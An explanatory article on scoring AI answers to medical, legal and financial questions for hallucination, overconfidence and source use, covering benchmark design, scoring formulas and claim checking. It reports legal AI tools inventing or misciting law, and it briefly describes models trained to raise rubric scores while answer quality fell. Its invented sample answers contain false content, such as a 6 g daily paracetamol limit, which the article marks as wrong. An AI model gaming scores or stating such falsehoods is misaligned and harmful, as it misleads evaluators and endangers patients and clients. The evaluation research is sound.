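# Scoring AI answers to medical, legal and financial questions for hallucination, overconfidence and use of sources

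## What these rubrics score and how a score is computed

A rubric is a written set of criteria, with points or levels, for scoring an answer. Rubrics come from schools and universities, where teachers use them to mark essays. Researchers now also use them to score free-text answers from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of these answers concern someone's health, legal position or money, where hallucination, overconfidence and poor source awareness matter especially. Researchers have studied how to score these faults most in medicine, less in law and least in finance.

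Suppose someone asks, "My calf has been sore and swollen since a long flight. What is it?" and the model replies, "You have pulled a muscle." The answer may be right, but it is overconfident because a blood clot in the leg causes the same symptoms and nothing in the question rules one out.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reports a hallucination by an AI research tool from the legal database Westlaw. The tool produced a statement that a paragraph of the US Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure makes the deadlines in those rules jurisdictional, meaning that a court loses its power over a matter once the deadline passes. The Rules contain no such paragraph, and a 2004 Supreme Court decision makes the claim itself unlikely to be true.

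An investor asks how much of a company's debt falls due next year, and the AI answers, "About $400 million, according to market reports." The figure may well be right, but the answer has poor source awareness because it doesn't name the company's annual report, which would settle the question, or offer any other way to check.

### Three faults that come apart

A hallucination is a plausible claim that is false, or that cites a source which does not support it. Magesh and colleagues use a definition of this kind for law. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, also include content with no external evidence behind it, even though some of it may turn out to be true. *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) counts only statements without qualifying language, so it excludes a false diagnosis qualified by a suitable "could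 be". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, likewise refer to "confident, plausible falsehoods". Counting only confident falsehoods is close to how people use the word, but an evaluator who does so can't tell whether a new model makes fewer factual errors or just hedges more often.

An answer is overconfident when its wording is surer than the evidence, or its chance of being right, justifies. The usual remedies are to hedge, with words such as "probably" or "may", or to abstain, by declining to answer or saying that the answer is not known. Precision can also signal confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares the models to a student bluffing in an exam, who writes "September 30" when "Sometime in autumn" would be honest. *Humans overrely on overconfident language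 models, across languages* (2025) measures overconfidence as the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong. This rate is useful for comparing models over many questions, but it would miss the calf answer if the muscle really was pulled. That answer would still be overconfident, because its wording is surer than anyone could be from the question.

Source awareness is how well an answer shows where its claims come from and leads the reader to the primary source, the document that settles the point, such as a statute, judgment, clinical guideline, trial report or company filing. Magesh and colleagues give the example of asking whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. "Yes" with a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 judgment that decided the question, is grounded. "Yes" with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a 1966 case about police questioning, is misgrounded.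 "Yes" with no citation is ungrounded. All three answers get the law right, but the study counts the *Miranda* answer as a hallucination, because it credits a source with something the source doesn't contain, and the uncited answer as only incomplete. A misattributed citation is therefore both a hallucination and a failure of source awareness, but in other cases an answer can have one problem without the other.

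An answer can also be wrong without sounding uncertain. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models (models that anyone can download), once in full and once with a key detail removed. Two raters scored correctness and wording separately. Only 24.7% of wrong answers were hedged, compared with 11.1% of right ones, and 64.0% of the hedged answers were wrong. Hedging was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.56 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

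Those figures have two limitations. The raters counted any plain statement as unhedged, and only 2.1% of the wrong answers used words as strong as "definitely". Most of the questions were trivia and general knowledge, with 28 from a test of clinical knowledge, two from a law test and none from a finance test, so the percentages may be quite different for real patients and clients. Still, they show that a score for correctness can't replace a score for confidence.

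A false claim can also carry a real citation. In an early trial by Magesh and colleagues, Lexis+ AI, a research tool from the legal publisher LexisNexis, answered a question on abortion law with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The answer linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that describes *Casey* and that no court has overturned. Anyone who checked only that the cited case exists would have passed this answer. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because the reader has to read the judgment to notice them. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) found the same problem in medicine. For each of the five models it tested, between roughly 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Those models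 and rates are long out of date.

### Rubrics, multiple choice and overall impressions

Each line of a rubric is called a criterion. A grader, either a person or a language model (an "LLM judge"), marks each criterion as met or not met, or gives it a level. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls rubrics made of yes-or-no criteria "atomic" and rubrics that rate several separate qualities "analytic".

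People with professional training often write the criteria, and a model does the grading. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 legal and financial professionals wrote 1,100 tasks with 10 to 30 criteria each. One task is to explain how a bank can keep its liquidity coverage ratio above the legal minimum during a market shock. This ratio is a regulatory measure of whether the bank could survive a month of heavy withdrawals. An answer earns 10 points for stating the formula correctly and 7 for saying that the bank should use borrowing arranged in advance. An LLM judge marks the criteria one at a time as met or not.

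A multiple-choice test needs no rubric, because a program can compare the letter the model picks with the key. This takes little effort and gives repeatable results, and *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of ways to grade legal answers, rates closed formats as more reliable than rubrics. But a letter contains no wording or sources, so the test can't check for overconfident wording or wrong sources. *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs* points out that choosing among A, B, C and D hardly represents the free writing that medical tasks demand. Right-or-wrong marking also favours a guess over an honest "I don't know", because a blind guess among four options earns a quarter of a point on average and an abstention earns nothing.

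Percentages from the two formats mean different things. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, a review of 39 medical benchmarks, lists 78.6% for GPT-4 on MedQA, a multiple-choice test, and 60% for o3, a later model, on HealthBench, a rubric-scored test from OpenAI. The MedQA figure is the share of questions answered correctly, while the HealthBench figure is an average share of points, so it does not mean that o3 advised 60% of patients well.

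The older way to grade free text is to read the answer and give it a number based on overall impression. One set of grading instructions in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) bases the score on the impression "most often gained from a single reading of the response". Experts who grade this way disagree a lot. Nagl recounts a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.96 for the average of all 17 professors' grades. In a German mock exam, 15 or 16 graders marked each script using a model solution but no point scheme. The highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by an average of 6.47 points, on a scale that runs to 18.

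This is much of the reason why evaluators adopted rubrics. When language models grade by impression, their grades also shift with the length of the answer and the phrasing of the grading prompt, which is why *FIRE* (2026), a financial benchmark, uses rubrics. There is some evidence that criteria help. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), LLM judges with a rubric did not favour long answers or answers from their own model, though the test covered only one model from each developer and can't rule out favouritism in general. But Nagl notes that people with the same rubric still differ in severity and interpret the same criterion differently.

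A rubric is not always the best way to tell a good answer from a bad one, either. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three deliberately different levels of quality. Practising lawyers then scored answers with rubrics and also compared them in pairs. The comparisons recovered the intended order far better, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150 (1 would be a perfect match), and took less than half the time. The study covers only one way of producing better and worse answers and one set of rubrics, but the gap is too large to dismiss. However, a pairwise preference doesn't record why one answer won, so anyone who wants to know whether an answer contained a false claim or sounded overconfident needs a rubric item for that specific fault.

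### The usual formula

Most criteria carry positive points for something the answer should contain. Some carry negative points for a fault. Add up the points of every criterion that the answer meets, negative ones included, and divide by the total of the positive points:

score = points earned ÷ positive points available

HealthBench uses this formula, and Akyürek and colleagues adopted it for law and finance, with whole-number points from −10 to +10. An answer that "meets" a negative criterion has the fault it describes, which can confuse newcomers.

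Another answer to the swollen calf question is better than the one above. It mentions a possible clot and urges a same-day examination, but it omits the emergency signs and gives false reassurance about redness. The criteria are invented for illustration.

| Criterion | Points | Grader's finding | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a blood clot as a possible cause | +10 | Met | 10 |
| Advises a medical examination the same day | +5 | Met | 5 |
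| Lists signs that call for emergency care, such as chest pain | +5 | Not met | 0 |
| States that a leg without redness cannot have a clot | −8 | Fault present | −8 |

The answer earns 10 + 5 + 0 − 8 = 7 points. The available positive points total 20, which excludes the −8. The score is therefore 7/20 = 0.35. Without the false reassurance, it would have been 15/20 = 0.75.

A worse answer that met only the last criterion would score −8/20 = −0.4. Evaluators treat negative scores differently. The procedure in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) raises each negative score to zero before averaging. Akyürek and colleagues average the scores for all the questions first and raise the result to zero only if it is negative. For two answers scoring 0.35 and −0.4, the first procedure gives 0.175 and the second gives 0.

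Other variants change the score of a single answer. To compare types of criteria, Akyürek and colleagues also measure how far an answer's total is above the worst possible total, as a share of the range from worst to best. In the calf example the worst total is −8 and the best is 20, so the answer gets (7 + 8)/(20 + 8), or about 0.54. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), which scores clinical notes, allows only positive points. Under that rule the calf rubric would lose its last line, and the answer would get 0.75 despite its false reassurance. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) splits 100 points equally among the criteria. On some of its scales a criterion earns full points if met, half if partly met, nothing if omitted and minus half if the answer gets it wrong, so an error lowers the score more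 than an omission. One answer there met one criterion of seven, partly met three and omitted three, for a score of 35.71. A score of 0.35 or 0.75 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which formula was used.

A made-up citation would not change the calf answer's score, because none of the four criteria mentions references. If the answer added "A 2021 trial in the *Journal of Travel Thrombosis* confirmed this," and neither the trial nor the journal existed, the grader would still credit the mention of a clot and the advice to see a doctor, give no points for the missing emergency signs, and deduct points for the false remark about redness. The total would still be 10 + 5 + 0 − 8 = 7 out of 20, or 0.35. Grading instructions can make this strict. Those in *PLawBench* (2026), a legal benchmark, tell the grader to score each item independently and follow the assigned points. The sample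 rubric in Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public version of the test's code, has a criterion worth −8 for fabricated clinical information. If the calf rubric had a similar criterion for invented references, the same answer would score −1 out of 20, or −0.05.

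## Writing the criteria

The calf answer lost no points for its invented journal because nobody had written a criterion about references. The people who write a rubric decide most of what it can detect before any grader sees an answer. They choose whether experts or models draft the criteria, whether each question gets its own set, how graders mark them, how much each one counts and how many there are.

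### Experts or models

Physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations. *Health-SCORE* (2026), which proposes a cheaper set of reusable criteria, notes that the work took 262 physicians and 11 months. For PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues required legal writers to have a law degree and finance writers to have a master's degree, the CFA qualification or at least six years' experience. A second expert edited each rubric, and independent experts later accepted 93.9% of the criteria.

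Experts can still write criteria that the evidence doesn't support. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench for having no formal link between its criteria and medical evidence. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, looked for such links in HealthBench Professional, a later and smaller benchmark of clinicians' own queries. The search, done largely by a language model, found guideline passages that supported 881 of the 985 clinical criteria (89%) and guidelines that contradicted 28. An answer that follows the guidelines could lose points on those 28.

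Language models write criteria far more cheaply, but their criteria tend to be vague. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models given no examples wrote criteria that were broadly sensible but too generic to be much use. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives a case in which a model-written rubric omits an essential criterion, so a factual error in the answer goes unchecked.

*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of writer directly. Three experts annotated 85 rubrics over four rounds and identified eight kinds of defect, stopping when they found no new ones.

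| Defect | What is wrong | Human-written rubrics | Model-written rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Words such as "clear" or "appropriate", with nothing to pin them down | 52.6% | 86.7% |
| Non-atomic | Several requirements share one mark | 26.3% | 60.0% |
| Ungrounded | The grader must check a fact but has no reference answer, source or procedure | 42.1% | 46.7% |
| Misaligned or rigid | The criterion rewards the wrong thing, or demands more than the question did | 63.2% | 20.0% |
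| Missing criteria | Part of the question has no criterion | 47.4% | 36.7% |
| Redundant | Two criteria score the same thing | 26.3% | 23.3% |
| Low signal | Good and bad answers get almost the same score | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| Hackable | Padding can earn full marks | 0.0% | 13.3% |

People tend to write criteria that are too strict, for example by insisting on one method where several would do, and models tend to write criteria that are too loose. I would not rely on the exact figures. The human percentages are all multiples of one nineteenth, so they may come from as few as 19 rubrics, and the rubrics were for general instruction-following, coding, writing and research tasks, with no special focus on medicine, law or finance. It is also unclear how much the defects matter. Model-written rubrics that led an LLM judge to disagree with people had 3.66 defects on average, compared with 3.15 for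 the others, a weak correlation of 0.16.

Still, the human pattern reappears in medicine. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) used five language models to check HealthBench Professional for RIFT defects. By majority vote, the models judged 55.9% of the criteria misaligned or rigid and 89.1% of the conversations to lack a criterion they needed. The models agreed only slightly on which criteria were defective, so these rates are rough too.

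Japanese clinicians who reviewed a translated part of HealthBench for *JHealthBench-L* (2026) found a clearer example, a rubric with six criteria that no answer can satisfy together. A 50-year-old with no family history of cancer asks which screenings to have. Two of the criteria, worth 7 points each, reward listing screenings for other conditions and giving general lifestyle advice, while the other four penalise straying from the question.

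Qi and colleagues suggest having models draft a broad set of criteria, which experts then correct and make more precise. That division seems sensible here, because a model can easily propose "check the dose", but an expert has to supply the right dose.

### Generic or question-specific

*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) contrasts a criterion that requires guidance on the paracetamol dose for a user who weighs 50 kg with one that requires "all relevant clinical facts". A grader with no medical training can mark the first, but must already know which facts are relevant to mark the second. *RubricRAG* found that human-written, question-specific rubrics helped LLM judges tell good answers from bad ones better than coarser rubrics did.

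Question-specific criteria take more work because each question needs new ones. Generic criteria avoid this work and make scores on different questions easier to compare. *WHBench* (2026) applies the same 23 criteria, including one on citations and guideline support, to all its questions about women's health. But a generic criterion may not fit every question. For example, one reusable criterion in *Health-SCORE* requires the answer to provide a combination therapy, which is right for some illnesses and wrong for others. The evaluator therefore needs a way to select the criteria that apply.

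Question-specific criteria can also reward an answer for covering the listed facts even when it gets the main decision wrong. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained models on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, then scored them on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Under one common way of adding up the points, scores on the question-specific criteria rose, but scores on the physician-agreed criteria fell below those of the untrained model. This is a good reason to keep some shared criteria, although a language model did the scoring, so the result doesn't prove that patients would be worse off.

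The best mix of question-specific and generic criteria depends on the fault. Overconfidence needs question-specific criteria, because how sure an answer should be depends on the question. Source awareness mostly needs them too, because the primary source may be a statute for one question and an annual report for another. Hallucination needs both kinds. A writer can foresee the common false claims about leg clots, but not the made-up *Journal of Travel Thrombosis*, which only a generic criterion about invented references would catch.

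### Met or not met, or a graded scale

HealthBench and PRBench grade each criterion as met or not met. This is quick, and two graders can disagree in only one way. But a partly right answer gets full credit or none for a criterion, and small differences in wording decide which. Under HealthBench's grading prompt, which *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reprints, an answer must satisfy every part of a compound criterion but need not include every example listed.

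Suppose a criterion worth 10 points requires "at least one of" four warning signs. An answer that mentions one sign gets all 10 points, but if the criterion is split into four equal ones, the same answer gets 2.5. If the original criterion instead requires "all of" the signs, an answer that mentions three gets nothing, and splitting raises its score to 7.5. Dixit and Hosseini split criteria this way throughout HealthBench Professional and had the same judge regrade the same answers. In the affected conversations, splitting "at least one of" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 percentage points, and in one test splitting "all of" criteria raised them by 19. Across the whole benchmark, the two effects partly cancelled out and the ranking of six models did not change.

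Splitting a bundled criterion isn't automatically better, because a doctor may have meant "at least one of". But bundling is a bad idea when the goal is to separate the three faults. If an answer fails "gives the correct dose and cites the guideline", the mark doesn't show whether the dose was wrong or the citation was missing. PRBench has a rule against bundling, yet one of its sample criteria gives 10 points only to an answer that states all four listed steps.

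A graded scale suits confidence better than it suits most qualities, because an answer can be slightly or far too sure. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) scores expressed uncertainty from 1 to 5. On the calf question, "You've pulled a muscle, but please consult a doctor" would probably get a 2, the level for a generic hedge that ignores the specific doubt. "Without a scan, I can't exclude a clot" would get a 3, because it names the source of the doubt. To get a 5, an answer must separate what is established, probable, possible and unresolved, explain the important doubts and, where relevant, suggest a proportionate next step.

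A criterion with several levels is harder to write, because the writer must describe each level well enough for two graders to choose the same one. *WHBench* marks most criteria as met or not met and uses three levels for the other four, including agreement with guidelines.

### Positive and negative points

HealthBench and PRBench both use weights from −10 to +10. Akyürek and colleagues had PRBench's writers choose a level of importance before a number, to make the weights more consistent. Essential content is worth 8 to 10 points, important content 4 to 7, and optional detail 1 to 3. The negative levels mirror these. Minor tangents lose 1 to 3 points, and errors that make the whole answer invalid or harmful lose 8 to 10.

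A later version of RIFT adds badly set weights as a separate defect. Qi and colleagues could test 48 human-written rubrics for this defect, and 10 of them tended to give more points to the criteria that a panel considered less necessary.

A writer can penalise a false claim with negative points or reward its absence with positive ones, and the choice changes the score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converted HealthBench's negative criteria into rewards for avoiding the fault, and every score went up. In the calf rubric, the −8 for false reassurance about redness would become +8 for omitting it, and the available total would rise from 20 to 28. An answer of only "I don't know" would then score 8/28, or 0.29, instead of 0. An evaluator who wants to reward abstention would do better to add a criterion for it than to rely on this side effect.

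Writers and graders mix up the signs of negative criteria. The reviewers for *JHealthBench-L* flagged 67 items, and about a third of the problems, including wrong signs, duplicates and unfinished text, came from HealthBench's original criteria.

### How many criteria

| Benchmark | Field | Questions | Criteria | Average per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Health | 5,000 | 48,562 | 9.7 |
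| HealthBench Professional | Clinicians' queries | 525 | 1,135 | 2.2 |
| PRBench | Law and finance | 1,100 | 19,356 | 17.6 |
| PLawBench | Law | 850 | about 12,500 | about 15 |

Using more criteria covers more of the question, but the criteria take longer to write and mark, they overlap more often, and each fault lowers the score by less. For example, an invented reference worth −8 points lowers the score by 0.40 when the positive points total 20, and by 0.08 when they total 100. With two criteria per question, as in HealthBench Professional, each criterion has a large effect on the score, and anything else in the answer goes unscored. HealthBench Professional also adjusts its scores for answer length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) describes.

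These totals don't break the criteria down by the three faults. HealthBench sorts its conversations into seven themes, one of which is responding under uncertainty, and its criteria into five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* explains that the accuracy axis covers both factual errors and failure to signal uncertainty, so a low accuracy score could mean hallucination, overconfidence or both. No axis is about sources. For HealthBench Professional, the closest count is in *Position*, which separates the 985 clinical criteria from 150 on matters such as formatting and asking for context.

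PRBench comes closer. Its legal and finance halves both have a category called "Handling Uncertainty", but this covers stating assumptions, asking questions and setting out alternative scenarios when the facts are incomplete. An answer could do all that and still state the law with too much confidence. For sources, the finance half has "Process Transparency & Auditability", which rewards formulas, reasoning steps, references and data that another professional could check. The legal half has no equivalent. Its "Legal Accuracy" category requires statements of law to be consistent with verifiable sources, but an answer can meet that requirement without naming any. False claims fall under legal or financial accuracy. Akyürek and colleagues designed the questions to need no outside tools, so PRBench is a weak test of whether a model can find and cite documents.

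*PLawBench* covers 13 scenarios in three kinds of work: advising members of the public, analysing cases and drafting documents. It too is organised by legal task, not by type of fault. Anyone who wants to use these benchmarks to measure hallucination, overconfidence or source awareness would first have to label each criterion with the fault it tests for.

### Wording a criterion for each fault

The following criteria are invented, apart from the badly worded one for overconfidence. They use examples from the previous section.

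| Fault | Badly worded | Repaired | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | "Contains no hallucinations" | "States that a paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure makes the deadlines in the Rules jurisdictional (no such paragraph exists)" | −8 |
| Overconfidence | "Does not overstate certainty" | "Gives a pulled muscle as the cause without saying that a blood clot is still possible" | −8 |
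| Poor source awareness | "Cites reputable sources" | "Names the company's latest annual report as the place to check the debt figure" | +6 |

The criterion "Contains no hallucinations" is ungrounded in RIFT's terms. The grader would have to check every claim without being told where to look or when to stop. The repaired version includes the correct fact, so the grader only has to compare the answer with it, but it catches only that one error. A second, generic criterion could cover invented authorities if it sets out a procedure, such as "Cites a case or rule that a search of Westlaw does not find."

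*ExecRubrics* (2026) gives "does not overstate certainty" as an example of a criterion that leaves the real decision to the judge. The repaired criterion names the possibility that the answer must leave open, so a vague "I could be wrong" doesn't meet it. It also helps to reward the right degree of confidence as well as penalize the wrong one. In an example from *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), someone wants a definitive statement about saffron tea for mild depression. An answer loses 10 points for claiming that the tea works as well as antidepressants, gains 8 for explaining that it may help mood but isn't enough as a treatment, and gains 7 for discussing the trials while leaving the effect uncertain. The writer should also check that no other criterion conflicts with this one, such as by rewarding "a clear diagnosis" when the question doesn't permit one.

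The criterion "Cites reputable sources" is subjective and easy to game, since three reputable but irrelevant links might satisfy it. A better criterion names the document that settles the question. A separate criterion could give further points for citing the page or note, so that an answer that names only the document still gets some credit.

Well-worded criteria won't make graders agree every time. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that most disagreement was specific to the individual case, and that the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a case was missing information.

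### The Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score

*Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (Ahuja, 2026), a financial rubric by a single practitioner, is the opposite in nearly every respect. It scores every piece of work on the same seven dimensions, each from 0 to 5, with no negative points. It covers five investment banking tasks: extracting bond terms, extracting share-offering terms, finding clauses in past deals, writing company profiles and comparing mergers.

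The dimensions are factual accuracy, evidence traceability (whether a reviewer can find the source of each claim), numerical consistency, workflow completeness (whether the model did every step), source discipline (whether it added anything the source doesn't support), decision usefulness, and reviewability, meaning whether someone could verify the output and reproduce how the model got there. In general, 0 means unusable, 3 means acceptable once a reviewer has checked specific claims, and 5 means ready for use. Each dimension also has its own descriptions. These are the two closest to source awareness, in paraphrase:

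| Score | Evidence traceability | Source discipline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sources | Invented content, or assertions with no basis in the source |
| 1 | Some sources, but most claims are untraceable | Several unsupported assumptions or passages of padding |
| 2 | Patchy sourcing, so the reviewer can't reliably find the passage | Padding or unsupported inferences distort the work |
| 3 | Most important claims are traceable, one or two with effort | Mostly disciplined, with a little padding or a weak inference |
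| 4 | Every important claim leads to a specific passage | Stays within the source throughout |
| 5 | Also keeps quotation and paraphrase clearly apart | Also admits gaps in the evidence where relevant |

Factual accuracy, numerical consistency and source discipline relate to hallucination, while traceability and reviewability relate to source awareness. Overconfidence has no dimension of its own, and only the top level of source discipline comes close to measuring it. The dimensions also overlap. An invented attribution is a reason to score 0 on both factual accuracy and source discipline, so the same mistake is penalized twice.

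The total is a weighted average, and Ahuja suggests different weights for different types of work:

| Dimension | Extraction | Retrieval | Synthesis | Comparison | Drafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 20% | 10% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Traceability | 15% | 30% | 25% | 15% | 15% |
| Numerical consistency | 25% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 5% |
| Completeness | 10% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 10% |
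| Source discipline | 15% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Usefulness | 5% | 10% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Reviewability | 10% | 15% | 10% | 5% | 15% |

An output that scores 1 for traceability and 5 for everything else gets 4.4 overall when weighted as an extraction task and 3.8 as a retrieval task. Ahuja recommends at least 4.0 overall for high-stakes use and no dimension below 3, so this output would fail either way. The weights come from professional judgment, not data, and the published results use equal weights instead.

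Four language models judged 104 outputs from four models. The judges' average scores were 4.31 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.30 for Claude Opus 4.7, 4.09 for GPT-5.5 and 3.15 for Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model. All four judges put Llama last. Traceability accounts for part of the gap. On company profiles, the main judge gave Llama 1.67 for traceability and each of the other models 4.67.

Otherwise, the judges agreed only modestly, with an average correlation between pairs of 0.43 to 0.54 on each dimension. When Ahuja compared how the judges ranked the 20 combinations of model and task, the two Claude judges matched closely (0.94), while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly matched (0.03). Ahuja sees this as a sign that judges favour their own model family. That may be part of the reason, but even unbiased judges could easily disagree about levels that depend on words like "notable" and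 "minor". Either way, the judges disagree too much for the order of the top three models to mean much.

Ahuja cut every document to about 6,000 tokens, a few thousand words, so the test mostly covers the opening pages of long filings and would miss an error about a clause on page 90. No bankers or compliance reviewers graded the outputs, so the correlations measure how closely language models agree with one another, not whether a professional would accept the work.

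## How to score hallucinated claims

To catch errors that the writers of a rubric didn't foresee, such as the invented *Journal of Travel Thrombosis*, a grader has to start from the answer itself and check it claim by claim. The procedure has six steps:

1. Split the answer into claims, each a single statement that someone could check.
2. Drop anything that nobody could check, such as good wishes.
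3. Search for evidence about each remaining claim.
4. Mark each claim as supported, contradicted, lacking evidence either way, or credited to a source that doesn't contain it.
5. Rate how much harm each faulty claim could do.
6. Count the faulty claims, and divide by the number of claims or the number of answers.

In this invented example, an adult asks how to take paracetamol for a headache, and a model replies: "Paracetamol, which Americans call acetaminophen, relieves headaches. Adults can take 1 g at a time, at least four hours apart, up to 6 g in 24 hours. Too much can damage the liver. Many cold and flu remedies also contain it, according to the World Health Organization's Model List of Essential Medicines. British pharmacies sell more of it in January than in any other month. Feel better soon!"

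The grader drops the last sentence and checks eight claims.

| Claim | Verdict | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Americans call paracetamol acetaminophen | Supported | |
| Paracetamol relieves headaches | Supported | |
| Adults can take 1 g at a time | Supported | |
| Doses should be at least four hours apart | Supported | |
| Adults can take up to 6 g in 24 hours | Contradicted: the usual limit is 4 g | Serious |
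| Too much can damage the liver | Supported | |
| Many cold and flu remedies contain it, according to the WHO list | True, but the list doesn't contain it | Minor |
| British pharmacies sell most of it in January | No evidence found | None |

Of the answer's eight claims, one is false (12.5%). Two are hallucinations (25%), because a claim credited to the wrong source also counts as a hallucination. If the grader counts the January claim too, the total is three (37.5%). All three figures describe the same answer, so a hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing which kinds of claims were counted.

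### Splitting, dropping and rating harm

There is no single correct way to split an answer into claims. A grader who treats the whole sentence about doses as one claim gets six claims instead of eight, which raises the hallucination rate from 25% to 33%. To compare two models fairly, an evaluator needs to split both models' answers in the same way.

Splitting can also change the meaning. "It relieves headaches" can't be checked until someone replaces "it" with "paracetamol". If the splitter turns "one small trial suggests that the drug helps" into "the drug helps", the checker will mark the model down for certainty that the splitter introduced. So hedges and attributions have to stay with the claim.

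Scoring each claim separately can miss a dangerous omission. If the paracetamol answer had given no daily limit, it would no longer contain the dangerous false claim, and its hallucination rate would fall. But someone who took 1 g every four hours, day and night, would still take 6 g a day. Only a criterion written for that question, such as "gives the 4 g daily limit", would catch the omission.

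A false assumption in the question can go unnoticed in the same way. Magesh and colleagues describe a question that wrongly assumed Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had not joined the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision. Ask Practical Law AI, a legal research tool from Thomson Reuters, did not correct the mistake and added more false information about the case. A splitter given only the answer could catch the additions but might miss the false assumption, so it needs the question too.

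Dropping uncheckable statements is risky because advice often rests on a factual claim. For example, a grader who drops all advice would drop "This fund suits cautious investors", which implies a checkable claim about how much the fund's price moves. It is safer to extract the implied claim, drop only the rest, and record how many statements were left out.

Rating harm takes professional knowledge. Writing 6 g instead of 4 g may look like a small slip to someone with no medical training. For *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) wrote medical questions themselves from public material and had a physician supply plausible diagnoses. They report learning "the hard way" that experts have to be involved from the start, because hallucination scores lack validity when experts join late.

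### SAFE and the search for evidence

Much of today's automated claim checking follows the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which Wei and colleagues published in 2024. An earlier method, FActScore, split model-written biographies into small facts and checked each one. SAFE extended this approach to many more topics by giving the checker a search engine.

In *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a language model splits an answer into claims that make sense on their own. For each claim, the model writes a Google query, reads the results and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim.

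SAFE's usual score rewards an answer for being both accurate and detailed. Let S be the number of supported claims, N the number of unsupported ones, and K the number of supported claims that the evaluator considers enough. Then:

precision = S ÷ (S + N)

recall = S ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The choice of K strongly affects the score. *FactAlign* (2024), a study of how to train models to make fewer false claims, set K at 100 and told the models to give as many details and examples as possible. With K = 100, the paracetamol answer, which has five supported claims out of eight, scores only 0.09. Correcting the other three would raise the score to just 0.15, because eight true claims are still far short of 100. With K = 8, the corrected answer would score 1. F1@100 was designed for long, encyclopedic answers and is a poor fit for a patient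 who needs four facts about a dose.

SAFE's main weakness is that it reads only the short extracts on a search results page. As Fan and colleagues point out, the passage that settles a claim may be in a table or footnote further down the source page. SAFE can then mark a true claim as unsupported, or accept a false one because an ambiguous extract seems to support it. This matters for professional questions because a dose limit is often in a table, and a company's debt repayments are usually in the notes to its accounts.

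Where the checker searches also affects the result. *FactAlign* replaced Google with Wikipedia to save money. Across answers, its count of supported claims correlated at 0.93 with SAFE's, but its count of unsupported claims, which a hallucination score depends on, correlated at only 0.82. Wikipedia would probably be a worse substitute for checking a recent court ruling or a company filing.

### Why "no evidence found" does not mean "false"

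SAFE has only two verdicts, so it would mark both the 6 g dose and the January sales claim "not supported", even though the dose could injure someone and the sales claim may well be true. A search can fail because the claim is false, but also because the query was bad, the document is behind a paywall or nobody has published the figure.

Norman and colleagues count any unverified statement as a hallucination, including one with no source at all. Magesh and colleagues classify the uncited "Yes" about same-sex marriage as incomplete, but under Norman and colleagues' rule it is a hallucination. This rule makes sense for a tool that promises to cite everything, but calling the result a rate of false statements would be misleading.

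Whether uncertain claims count as hallucinations can change which model ranks first. Wizwand's *Hallucination Suppression on HealthBench Hallu*, a leaderboard for a medical hallucination test, lists separate rates for refuted and uncertain claims. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 had a refuted rate of 2.37 and an uncertain rate of 2.78, while Baichuan-M3-235B, a Chinese medical model, had 2.45 and 2.07. GPT-5.2 does slightly better if only refuted claims count, but Baichuan's model does better if both kinds count, with a total of 4.52 against 5.15. It is therefore better to report the two rates separately.

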